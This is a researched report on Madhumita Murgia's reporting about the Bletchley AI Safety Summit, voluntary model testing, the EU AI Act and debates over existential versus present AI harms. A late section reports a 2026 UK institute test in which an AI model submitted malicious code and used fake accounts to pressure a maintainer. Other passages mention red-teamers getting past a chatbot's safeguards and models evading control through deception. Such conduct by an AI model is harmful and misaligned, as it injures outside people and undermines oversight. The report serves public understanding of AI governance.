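# Madhumita Murgia's reporting on the Bletchley AI Safety Summit and international AI regulation

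## Murgia's job at the Financial Times and the Bletchley Park summit

Madhumita Murgia, a technology journalist, became the first artificial intelligence editor of the Financial Times in January 2023. That November, the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the English estate where codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed on a statement there about the risks of AI, but its promises are not legally binding. A month later, EU negotiators reached political agreement on the EU AI Act, which places legal duties on companies. Both events fell within Murgia's brief.

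### From immunology to AI editor

Murgia grew up in Mumbai, studied biology at Oxford and joined an Oxford team working on an AIDS vaccine, according to her agent's profile, PEW Literary's *Madhumita Murgia*. A master's degree in science journalism at New York University led to a first job at the technology magazine Wired. She was later technology editor of the Telegraph, joined the Financial Times in 2016 and spent several years as its European technology correspondent, according to Press Gazette's *FT creates AI editor role to lead coverage on new tech*.

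In *Finding the Humanity in an Automated World* (Hendrix, 2024), an interview for Tech Policy Press, Murgia said that she writes the stories that most interest her and works with correspondents around the world to decide which AI stories in their region or industry are worth doing. Press Gazette adds that her job includes lending expertise to other reporters, especially those in the San Francisco bureau. Roula Khalaf, the editor of the Financial Times, decided to create the post just before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. By then, Murgia and her colleagues Richard Waters and John Thornhill had followed AI for years, and they hoped to be "the rational voices" once the wider public took an interest.

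This arrangement makes it harder to tell what Murgia herself found or thinks, because she may have shaped a Financial Times story that somebody else signed. Only her byline or recorded words show which findings and views are hers.

In her book *Code Dependent* (2024), Murgia turned from the companies that build AI to the people who live with their systems. She told Hendrix that her scientific training had inclined her to trust new technology to solve problems, and that Wired in those days saw innovation through "very rose colored spectacles". The book took about two years, and its stories come from nine countries, according to SXSW London's *Madhumita Murgia*. In Maharashtra, in western India, she followed a doctor trying out software that detects tuberculosis in chest X-rays. In Nairobi she visited the homes of data labellers, who tag images and other material used to train AI systems. She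 found that the work had brought some of them sick pay and more dignity than manual or domestic labour. But many did not know which client they were working for, and many had signed agreements that forbade them to tell even a lawyer. She came away calling herself a realist about AI, and convinced that its errors fall mostly on people who are already vulnerable. She also went on covering companies, and PEW Literary records that her UK Press Award in 2024 was for stories on generative AI and its business impact.

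### Why Sunak called the summit

Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, had more than one aim for the summit. Fortune (2023) reported two weeks beforehand that it was part of an effort to put Britain at the forefront of AI and help shape rules for the industry worldwide. In a speech on 26 October, Sunak warned of an extreme and unlikely case in which "humanity could lose control of AI completely". ITPro Today contrasted this warning with the White House's focus on bias, lost jobs and national security. Sunak also wanted someone other than the developers to test new models. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) quoted him as saying at the close of the summit that companies should not "mark their own homework".

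The government also had a commercial motive. On the eve of the summit, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, told a reception at Google DeepMind's headquarters that the biggest risk was missing out on what AI could offer. Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, described the government as trying to balance taking the risks seriously with showing technology companies that Britain was open for business.

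### How the government drew the agenda

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for the public, defined AI safety broadly as preventing and reducing any kind of harm from AI, whether physical, psychological or economic, at any scale from one person to the whole world. The summit covered much less because officials narrowed the subject twice.

Officials first narrowed the summit's scope by type of system, to "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's ...". In late 2023 this chiefly meant the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, a UK government discussion paper published a week before the summit, gave these as examples. Officials also allowed for a few specialised systems with dangerous abilities.

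The definition is relative and sets no threshold of computing power or skill, so the frontier moves whenever a better model appears. The models that worried delegates in 2023 fell behind it long ago. The government knew the boundary was vague and said it was still working out where the frontier lay.

The summit's scope was also limited by type of risk. It would concentrate on misuse, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, and on loss of control, where an advanced system no longer follows human values and intentions. Officials wrote that they did not mean to play down misinformation, discrimination or mass automation, but that other forums were better placed to handle them. They said work was already under way in bodies including the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process, and through each country's domestic policy. That choice was disputed before the delegates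 arrived. Four of the government's five objectives for the meeting concerned safety, and the fifth was to showcase how safe AI could do good.

### Who came

The UK government planned for around 100 participants. About 150 came, according to its *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). They included US Vice President Kamala Harris, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, Elon Musk and OpenAI head Sam Altman, along with academics and some civil society groups, several of which complained about who was missing. On the first day, participants held round tables on the risks and who should deal with them. On the second, political leaders met the main AI developers and representatives of civil society.

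China's attendance was the summit's main diplomatic novelty, and the hosts limited its role. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, welcomed China's attendance but said it might not be appropriate for it to join some sessions among "like-minded countries", Fortune (2023) reported. The same article cited a Financial Times report that several of the Chinese academics at the summit had signed a statement calling for stricter measures than the governments had agreed.

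### What the Bletchley Declaration commits governments to

The Bletchley Declaration came out on the first morning. Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023) pointed out that it addressed the existing uses and harms of AI before turning to frontier AI. The signatories recognised that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and placed a particularly strong responsibility for safety on those models' developers.

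Under the joint agenda, governments would work on "identifying AI safety risks of shared concern", building a common scientific understanding of them, and on "building respective risk-based policies across our countries". The word "respective" leaves each government to write its own rules. The signatories also promised to support an international network of research on frontier safety and to work through existing institutions, including the G7, the OECD and the United Nations, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Global adversaries and allies reach first agreement on containing AI risks*.

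The Declaration is not binding. It has no penalties, no deadline for national laws and no body to check what governments do afterwards. Perrigo reported that officials did not try to agree on enforceable limits at Bletchley. The text was valuable because the US and China had both signed the same account of the danger. The Financial Times reported it as the first global commitment of its kind, according to the summary in OODA Loop's *US, China and 26 other nations agree to co-operate over AI development* (2023). Quartz carried a report that Harris urged Britain and the other countries to go further and faster.

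### What else the summit produced

The remaining announcements came from the British government, from groups of countries or from companies:

- Several governments and leading developers agreed that states should help test new models before release, a voluntary commitment.
- Britain turned its Frontier AI Taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, which took the name AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, as a note to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* explains.
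- Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, agreed to lead a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, with an advisory panel drawn from the participating countries.
- Britain, Canada, the US, the Gates Foundation and others announced an £80 million programme to support responsible AI in Africa.
- Donelan announced spending on new supercomputers, which the government said would make British AI computing 30 times more powerful.
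- South Korea and France were to host the next summits.

The summit went well by the organisers' own standards. A government insider had told the Financial Times that they wanted four results, and The Week's *Will Rishi Sunak's AI summit be a success?* lists three of them: a safety institute, an international panel to study the changing risks, and a named host for the next meeting. Sunak got all three, if Bengio's report and its advisers count as the panel. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* bases its verdict on a similar list. But a host can deliver these results largely by persuasion, because none required a company to change a product or a parliament to pass a law.

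The UK government recorded that several participants thought voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. Others suggested that in some circumstances developers should have to prove a model safe before deploying it, or that governments should test models during training. The participants left these stricter ideas for later meetings.

US President Joe Biden signed an executive order on the Monday of that week requiring companies to notify the federal government when they trained potentially dangerous models and to share safety test results before making them public. These were the firmest obligations on AI developers under discussion at Bletchley that week. In a speech in London on the Wednesday, Harris announced an American AI Safety Institute. Perrigo judged that these moves threatened to overshadow Britain's claim to lead on the subject, but the British foreign secretary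 played down that suggestion.

### Murgia's coverage, with dates

Murgia discussed the summit that week on a podcast from The Spectator, the British political weekly, with host Oscar Edmondson and the journalist James Heale. The 14-minute recording is titled "Was Rishi Sunak's AI summit a success?" in The Spectator's *Madhumita Murgia* listing.

Her largest piece of work on the summit's main theme, also from November 2023, is *Superintelligent AI*, a five-part series of the Financial Times podcast Tech Tonic that she presented with Thornhill. The first episode asks how close researchers are to human-level AI and whether a system far beyond it would pose an existential risk. The presenters put the question to people who disagree. Bengio was worried, and Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Meta, was not. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had been warning about superintelligent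 AI for more than two decades. Another episode asks whether chatbots think at all, and its guests include the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. Murgia took the question seriously enough to give it a series, but the guest lists don't show which side she was on.

Murgia's byline on the Financial Times's summit stories is unconfirmed. Fortune, The Week and OODA Loop credited the stories to the newspaper without naming a reporter. They therefore count as the paper's reporting and don't establish her opinion of the summit.

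The clearest example of Murgia's original reporting from this period came in January 2024, when she revealed two private meetings in Geneva. Scientists and policy experts from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had met Chinese AI experts there in July and October 2023 to discuss their shared worries about the technology. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* summarised the report for Italian readers and noted that governments knew of the talks. The second meeting took place the month before the Bletchley summit, while British ministers were debating which sessions China could attend.

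Murgia gave several interviews around the publication of *Code Dependent*. She talked about her move from immunology to journalism with the host of a podcast from the consultancy Oliver Wyman (Patel and Murgia, *Exploring The Human Stories Behind AI*). At a book event in New Delhi, she explained why she had written from the "sharp end of AI" (ThePrint, *‘Neither artificial, nor intelligent’*). She was still AI editor in 2026, when she appeared on Tech Tonic to talk about Google DeepMind.

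The interview with Hendrix of 18 June 2024 is the most useful of these for Murgia's views on how governments should handle AI, because it is long and in her own words. However, it is about her book and took place seven months after the summit. Bletchley comes up once, when Hendrix mentions that Murgia ends the book with ten questions to ask about any AI system, and calls them less grand than the Declaration. Murgia responds by discussing the questions, which include what a data labeller should earn and whether a person can appeal to a human against an automated decision.

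## Future catastrophe and present harm in governments' accounts of risk

In her June 2024 interview with Hendrix, Murgia complained that people seemed "much more comfortable having conversations about existential risk" than asking how AI already fails and whom it hurts. Existential risk means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI. She was contrasting it with present harms, such as police misidentifying someone or a courier's pay being cut without explanation. She made much the same case to Tammy Haddad ten days later on the podcast of the Washington AI Network (2024).

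Taken together, the interviews support the view that governments should look at the harm AI is already doing. On this view, people find distant catastrophe easier to discuss than present failure, largely because the makers of AI overlook messy human problems. The harm falls on people who are already vulnerable, and governments could measure it without understanding how a model works inside.

### The evidence for each step

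Murgia offered no count of speeches or meetings to show that existential risk gets attention more easily than present harm. The Bletchley agenda fits her impression fairly well, since officials chose to focus on misuse and loss of control and left discrimination to other forums. But she didn't cite the summit, and she blamed technologists more than ministers.

Her best illustration of the technologists' habit is an American researcher who built early facial recognition systems for the US Navy. She told Haddad that he knew the software recognised women and people of colour less reliably, but gave little thought to its possible effects because it was experimental. Ten or fifteen years later, the police, shops and bars were using the technology with the same flaws. He now worries that a mistaken match could get somebody hurt, and he wants regulation.

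Murgia listed single mothers, migrants, black and brown people and Uyghur Muslims as those who suffer. She told Hendrix that the harm happens because people trust a computer's answer more than they should, nobody is there to catch the mistakes, and the software then repeats them on a scale that no single official could. This explanation is plausible, and her cases show what can go wrong and how, but they can't show how common the harm is, because she went looking for people who had "collided" with AI systems.

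Murgia's claim about measurement matters most for policy. She told Haddad that governments feel locked out because they think the technology is too hard to understand or changes too fast. She called this a mistake, because "we can still measure the impacts" and laws against discrimination already exist. Yet she had told Hendrix that "we don't know how to audit the outcomes" and that the science of auditing needs much more investment. The two remarks are compatible if she meant that officials can measure the harm a system does in use but can't yet certify it as safe beforehand. But a government that relies on measuring harm can't act until someone has been hurt.

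### Amsterdam's list of children

Murgia gave Haddad the example of a system in Amsterdam that predicted whether a child would commit crimes. In 2015 the city added the Top400 to its existing Top600, a list of young repeat offenders. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, explained in EDRi's *Fighting for algorithmic justice* (2026) that a child could be put on the new list without a conviction. Being a suspect, changing schools often, witnessing violence at home or having a sibling on the Top600 could be enough.

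The city said it aimed to keep these minors from coming into contact with the police over serious crime, according to PILP-NJCM, a Dutch human rights litigation project. Each child had a director, who discussed the child's progress with a core team from the agencies involved. The municipality, the police, the public health service and youth protection all monitored the children.

Some names on the list came from ProKid+, a machine learning system that academics had designed with the Dutch police to predict which 12- to 18-year-olds would get involved in crime. The NZ Herald's review of *Code Dependent* listed some of the data the system used: a young person's address, relationships, truancy and arrests, even without a charge, and whether they had been the victim of a crime or had witnessed one. Being the victim of an attack could therefore raise a child's predicted risk of committing a crime.

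In the summer of 2016 the mayor's office wrote to a mother of two boys. One, who had often been in trouble with the police, was now on the list of violent young offenders. The other was on the list of teenagers who might become criminals. "It messed his life up," she told Murgia. According to the review, children couldn't understand why the city had singled them out, and often turned to crime because they felt the authorities already saw them as criminals. A young man on the Top600, whose older brother was on the Top400, told the Taipei Times (2021) that the police raided his home whenever there was a crime in the area and routinely stopped him in the street.

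A freedom-of-information request later revealed that city officials had little idea why the system had chosen some families over others. Murgia's point about measurement is strongest here, because officials who couldn't explain the model could still have counted police stops, school exclusions and later charges among the listed children, and compared them with similar children who were not on the list. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how many of the listed children would have offended anyway. The claim that the list drove them to crime rests mainly on what families said.

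It is also unclear how much of the damage AI caused. According to PILP-NJCM, ProKid+ helped place 125 of the 400 children and young people on the list, and Bits of Freedom wrote that the city used an algorithm for only two years. The other children and young people were added using criteria that people had written, and monitoring followed in both cases. A city with the same list and no software would probably have done much of the same harm. Murgia half concedes this, telling Hendrix that her book is partly about "broken AI systems with broken human systems".

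### Three ways of describing the danger

ProKid+ was far from the frontier of AI, so the Bletchley agenda would not have covered it. The organisers began with the most capable models and asked what might happen if somebody misused one or nobody could control it. EU legislators began mostly with a system's purpose, which is close to Murgia's own test. She told Hendrix that a tool for summarising meetings needs far less care than one that affects somebody's job or health.

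President Biden's executive order of October 2023 addressed both kinds of risk, and Murgia described it in two ways. In June 2024 she told Haddad that it looked "very practically at impacts of AI today" and not at a "futuristic Terminator scenario". Less than three months earlier, in *US UK ink AI pact modeled on intel sharing agreements* (2024), an article about a testing pact between the two countries, she had written that the order targeted AI models that might threaten national security.

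The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) supports both descriptions. Biden asked for a report on AI in criminal justice that had to cover crime forecasting and predictive policing, the category that includes Amsterdam's software. He also told the health secretary to publish a plan for automated benefits systems, including ways for people to appeal a refusal to a human reviewer, a requirement that matches one of Murgia's ten questions nearly word for word.

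But these parts of the order gave work to federal agencies, while Biden's main demands on AI developers concerned security. Companies building the most powerful models had to report their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of tests of whether it could help with biological weapons or hacking, or copy itself. Until officials set other limits, the reporting requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Biden's list of dangerous abilities included evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation".

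Murgia's June description fits much of the order's subject matter, and her April description fits what AI developers had to do. Her contrast with the Terminator goes too far, because Biden included loss of control in the order's definition of the models that developers had to report. According to the podcast's transcript, she added that "this is the same in the UK". That is harder to reconcile with her April article, in which she reported that Britain had no plans to regulate AI more broadly in the near term. President Trump rescinded the whole order in January 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset*, 2025).

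People on every side also used the word "existential" loosely. In April Murgia applied it to cyber attacks and the design of bioweapons, most of which would come nowhere near causing extinction. Vice President Harris applied it to harm to individuals in her London speech during the summit. If a faulty algorithm throws an old man off his healthcare plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" Michael Frank quoted the line in CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* as a diplomatic version of what many of the summit's critics were saying.

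### What the Chinese and Western scientists asked for

Scientists went further than governments that week. The computer scientist Andrew Yao was among the Chinese academics at the summit who had signed a statement on existential risk. The forum post *Chinese scientists acknowledge xrisk & call for international regulatory body* reproduces the main passages of the Financial Times report on the statement, including four demands. The statement itself, in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), is milder on one of these demands and more detailed on others.

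| As the Financial Times reported it | As the scientists wrote it |
|---|---|
| An international regulatory body | An international "coordination process" for advanced AI |
| Mandatory registration and auditing of advanced systems | Registration of models above a capability threshold, including open-source copies, and independent audits of frontier developers |
| Instant shutdown procedures | Red lines that, if a system crosses them, require its immediate termination along with all copies |
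| 30 per cent of developers' research budgets for safety | At least a third of AI research and development spending |

The newspaper also reported a warning that AI "will" pose an existential risk in the coming decades. The English version of the statement has "may", but the Chinese version has a word closer to "will", which could explain the newspaper's wording.

The signatories were not all Chinese. Yao had convened the meeting that led to the statement, at Ditchley Park near Oxford, with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. The Financial Times judged their proposals more focused on existential risk than Biden's order, which also covered discrimination and jobs, or the EU's draft law, which stressed rights such as privacy. Murgia made a similar distinction eight months later.

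Murgia's explanation for talk of extinction only partly fits this group. Many of them helped create modern AI, but most worked at universities, and they wanted outsiders to inspect developers, a form of the accountability she asks for. They also wrote about immediate dangers, including convincing misinformation and safety filters that are easy to bypass.

The warnings affected institutions in China. Yao and another signatory, Yi Zeng, now help lead the country's AI safety association, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts senior Chinese figures' attendance at Bletchley among the steps that led to the association.

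### Replies to the criticism

The discussions at Bletchley were broader than the agenda. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) collects the chairs' summaries of eight round tables. Three covered misuse, unpredictable leaps in ability (chaired by Yi Zeng) and loss of control. A fourth, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford, discussed crime, elections and inequality. Its participants wanted governments to clarify how existing rules on privacy and liability apply to AI, and to put a wide range of citizens on advisory boards. Murgia would disagree with little of this. Even the group on loss of control agreed that the models of 2023 posed no existential risk, although it found too little evidence to rule one out in the future.

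This shows that the delegates discussed more than extinction. It doesn't fully answer Murgia, because Schaake's group was discussing frontier AI in society, and the software that picked children in Amsterdam was a different kind of system.

Officials had already said that other forums were handling present harms. But Frank listed nine countries that attended Bletchley but belonged to none of three such forums: the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI. Kenya, where Murgia met data labellers, was one of the nine.

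Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day and defended the summit in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He argued that nobody had held such a conversation when the internet was young, and that daily cyber attacks are a result. But he did not defend a narrow focus on catastrophe. He recalled that a decade or two ago, governments prepared for a "Cyber 9/11" that never came and gave less attention to the flaws in ordinary software that let criminals steal data on an industrial scale. Like Murgia, he worried that hype about extinction would divert effort in the same way.

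Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues for keeping the subjects apart in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025). He thinks a single meeting on extreme risk, inclusion and social harm would confuse all three, set their advocates against one another and produce watered-down results. If attention is fixed, as Martin's history suggests, discussing extinction takes time away from cases like Amsterdam's. The loss is much smaller if separate groups of experts can work in separate channels.

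Murgia included both sides in the Financial Times series of Tech Tonic on superintelligent AI, with Bengio, who is worried, and Yann LeCun, who is not. The second episode asked why companies that worry about an existential threat from AI keep building it. Its guests included Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. In a later episode, Connor Leahy, who campaigns against the race to superintelligence, and Timnit Gebru, a leading critic of present harms, both explained their worries about the Extropians, a group of 1990s futurists with admirers in the industry. A copy of a later Financial Times story on scientists' red lines for AI, at Today in the Markets, credits her with additional reporting. So she has treated existential risk as news worth covering, whatever she thinks of how much attention it gets. *FT promotes Murgia to tech and AI news editor*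 (Roush, 2026) reports that the newspaper put her in charge of its global technology and AI news in November 2026.

### How the contrast has aged

The Paris summit of February 2025 unintentionally tested the idea that talk of extinction crowds out other concerns. France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and shifted its focus to innovation and investment, and President Macron announced €109 billion of private money. Speakers dismissed existential risk as science fiction from the opening address onwards, Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote, and presentations on security threats moved to hotels around the city. Yet discussion of current harms was "also notably muted", and the attention once given to extinction went to economic opportunity instead. One meeting can't settle the matter, but this one counts against the assumption that the two kinds of risk compete mainly with each other. The next summit,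 in Delhi in February 2026, was called the AI Impact Summit and kept the emphasis on economic benefits.

The public had also stopped talking about the end of the world and started using AI for work and school, according to *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), published in March by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy. In a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was quoted complaining about this change and writing that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026" than in 2023. Murgia's remark about what people find comfortable fit 2023, the year of the Bletchley summit, better than 2026.

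Later in 2026 the evidence on loss of control became more concrete. During a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on the project's maintainer. The model had internet access and its cyber safeguards were off, and the institute found that no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attack rate did not fall when researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. At Bletchley, the group on loss of control had called current systems "relatively easily controlled" and noted how little they could do in the real world. The test incident was far less serious than extinction, but Murgia's picture of loss of control as a matter for the far future no longer holds.

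Lawsuits have also attributed present harms to the most advanced models. Eight American state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following a suit by Florida in June, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) from Tech Policy Press. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says that it has built strong protections for younger users and wants to work with the states.

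These remain allegations, but the attorneys general are using the method Murgia recommended to governments. They argue from what happened to users, which doesn't require a theory of how the model works inside. ChatGPT was the type of system the Bletchley organisers had in view, but they had chosen to concentrate on misuse and loss of control.

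## Voluntary safety tests and binding law

On 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley summit, ten countries and the EU met ten AI developers to agree on how to test new models. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The developers were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China had signed the Bletchley Declaration a day earlier, but neither it nor any Chinese developer was part of this agreement.

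### What the companies promised

The agreement is the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a short statement by the British chair. Developers accepted responsibility for testing their own models and dealing with weaknesses. Governments planned to build their own testing teams, work towards common methods and share results with other countries where it was safe. Everyone agreed that tests should take place before and after release.

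No company promised to hand over any particular model. The statement does not specify what access testers would get, which could range from the ordinary chat window to a version without safeguards. It also sets no period for testing before a launch, and no consequence if a company refuses access or releases a model that did badly in testing.

It is also vague about which government does the testing. Each government recognised its growing role in arranging outside tests of frontier models "developed within their countries", working with others "as appropriate". Most of the ten developers were American, so this wording gave the US government the main responsibility. Britain could cite only a clause preserving the responsibilities of governments wherever a model is used.

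British officials and MPs read more into the agreement than this. Ian Hogarth, the chair of Britain's new AI Safety Institute, wrote that companies had agreed to let governments test models before release. In 2024 a committee of MPs found that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models before release. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the MPs wanted the next government to name any company that had refused, in breach of the Bletchley agreement. A refusal would go against the spirit of the agreement, but it is hard to find a sentence in the text that it would break. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies couldn't jump through hoops in every jurisdiction, and that Meta dealt mainly with the American institute.

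### The dispute of February 2024

The gaps led to a dispute within three months. *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* (Gale, 2024) summarises a February 2024 Financial Times report that companies were pressing the institute to work faster and wanted to know how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found a fault. People close to the companies pointed out that the companies had no legal duty to change a product or delay its release. A government spokesperson replied that where testers found risks, "we would expect them to take any relevant action ahead of launching". The newspaper saw the dispute as evidence that voluntary agreements have limits.

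The companies' questions were reasonable, since a firm can't plan a launch without knowing how long a test will take. But the government would have had to answer the same questions to write a binding rule, and it had put that work off.

The institute was also small. It acknowledged that month that it couldn't test "all released models" and would focus on the most advanced, according to a Guardian article on the website of Faculty, a London AI company. By May it had more than 30 technical researchers. Its first published results came from April tests of models that were already public, according to the AI Security Institute, as it has been called since 2025. The tests covered hacking, chemistry and biology, the strength of safeguards, and the ability to act autonomously. It had tested 16 models by the end of its first year (Hersey, 2024, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*).

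Voluntary testing has found real faults. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a team at the institute that attacks models to see what information it can extract. The team took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking tips. It passes such findings to the companies, and "they try to fix it, report something back to us", said Xander Davies, who leads the team. A developer has good reasons to cooperate when the testers are skilled and the repair is easy. Cooperation is harder to secure when fixing a fault would cause months of delay, and the institute can only try to persuade the developer.

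### Murgia's article on the US-UK pact

In April 2024 the British and American governments agreed that their safety institutes would work together. Murgia reported for the Financial Times that this was the world's first bilateral arrangement on AI safety. Ars Technica republished her article as *US UK ink AI pact modeled on intel sharing agreements*.

She reported that the institutes would exchange researchers and work together on independent tests of companies' models. Officials had modelled the partnership on the one between GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the US National Security Agency. British testing had so far focused on misuse, including cyber security. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, told her that Britain had no plans to regulate AI more broadly in the near term because the technology was changing too quickly.

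The official accounts match Murgia's on the practical arrangements. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* promised information sharing and staff exchanges. The IET's *US and UK sign landmark agreement to improve safety of AI* reports that the institutes also planned at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model.

Under the pact, as in GCHQ's intelligence sharing, the two governments share what they know because both see an advantage in it, and either can withhold information. Britain gained expertise and a closer relationship with the country where most of the developers were based, but no power over those developers.

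That weakness became obvious in September 2026, when Lucy Fisher and Murgia reported in the Financial Times that Anthropic had launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the British institute, although comparable American organisations had received it. British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic gave no public reason for its decision. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute was still working with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier.

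The newspaper's claim that this was the first time a company had kept a major model from the institute before launch is doubtful. Time had confirmed in 2025 that Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Pro without giving the institute access beforehand, and the MPs had complained of missing models a year earlier.

Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their newest models with the British testers until American authorities had examined them. A senior American official said this was the policy for every new frontier model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The companies had not confirmed the request when Kelly wrote. If the report is right, Washington was asking for a delay, which the Bletchley text allows. The US also relies on agreements with developers for its own tests, and it added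 new agreements in May 2026.

### What the EU requires

The EU AI Act is binding law in every member state. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators added duties for general-purpose AI models during the negotiations.

Article 53 applies to any company that offers such a model in the EU. The company must keep technical documents on how it trained and tested the model, and give them to regulators on request. It must explain the model's abilities and limits to businesses that build products on it. It must have a policy for obeying EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses a "systemic risk".

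Systemic risk means, roughly, a danger from the most capable models that could spread widely across the EU. Under Article 51, officials presume that a model poses this risk if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. This threshold is a tenth of the general one in President Biden's executive order. The company can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also classify models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

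Article 55 then requires the company to:

- test the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents and what it did about them
- protect the model and the computers that hold it from theft and attack.

The Commission can fine a company that breaks these rules up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Fines for practices that the Act bans, such as some kinds of social scoring, can reach 7 per cent or €35 million.

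### One new model under both systems

Suppose an American company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion finishes training a model in December 2026, using 5 × 10^25 operations. It wants to offer the model in Britain and the EU. Shortly before the launch, signs emerge that the model could help an amateur break into a hospital's computer network.

In Britain, the institute can ask to see the model, but the company can refuse. *Guardrails for growth*, published in November 2026 by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of a legal right of access among ten gaps in the country's arrangements. If the company cooperates, the institute will tell it about the fault. But the institute "is not a regulator", the committee's MPs wrote, and voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when the testers and the company disagree about the danger. The company decides whether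 to repair the model, delay it or release it as it is.

In the EU, the company should already have told the Commission about the model, because Article 52 gives developers two weeks to do so once they know a model will cross the threshold. The Commission's AI Office can demand the documents. If these aren't enough, or if the office needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require access to the source code. The company has a legal duty to reduce the risk to the hospital whether or not officials have noticed it.

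Even so, the company doesn't need the Commission's permission to launch. The Act has no licensing stage for general-purpose AI models, and the developer runs the required tests itself. The Commission's strongest power, under Article 93, is to request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model, but the company could be fined up to €600 million for ignoring the request.

The Act therefore lets officials force a repair, though possibly only after the model's release. It also gives them little power over a model that the company doesn't offer in the EU. Nor has the Act guaranteed every European body quick access to models. TNW reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing the older Mythos 5 in September 2026 after months of talks, but still had no access to Mythos 5.1. ENISA is separate from the AI Office and lacks its powers under the Act.

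The American government could stop this launch faster than either of them. In June 2026 it temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5 and another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, which cut off foreign users. It lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 in July.

### Murgia on the Act and the science of auditing

Murgia prefers binding law to voluntary promises, with reservations. She told Haddad on the Washington AI Network podcast in June 2024 that the Act was "a good starting point" but "not a perfect law". She said other countries could use it as a blueprint and choose the parts they wanted, and that companies would have to follow it to operate in Europe. She did not say which parts she would change.

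She compared it with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which had also caused "a lot of hand wringing" before it took effect. She values that law because of her own reporting. Around 2013 she tried to find out what data brokers knew about her. She had no legal way to request her records, so she turned to start-ups for help. The profile she pieced together showed that she rented a flat in a certain part of London and used a particular grocer because it was on her way home. People can now demand such records under the GDPR.

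Murgia overstated the law when she told Haddad that companies can no longer collect and sell people's health data, because the GDPR allows some uses with explicit consent. The comparison with the AI Act is also loose, because the GDPR gives individuals rights against companies that hold their data, while the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models are enforced mainly by the Commission. Someone harmed by a chatbot can't use Article 55 to make its developer hand over the test results.

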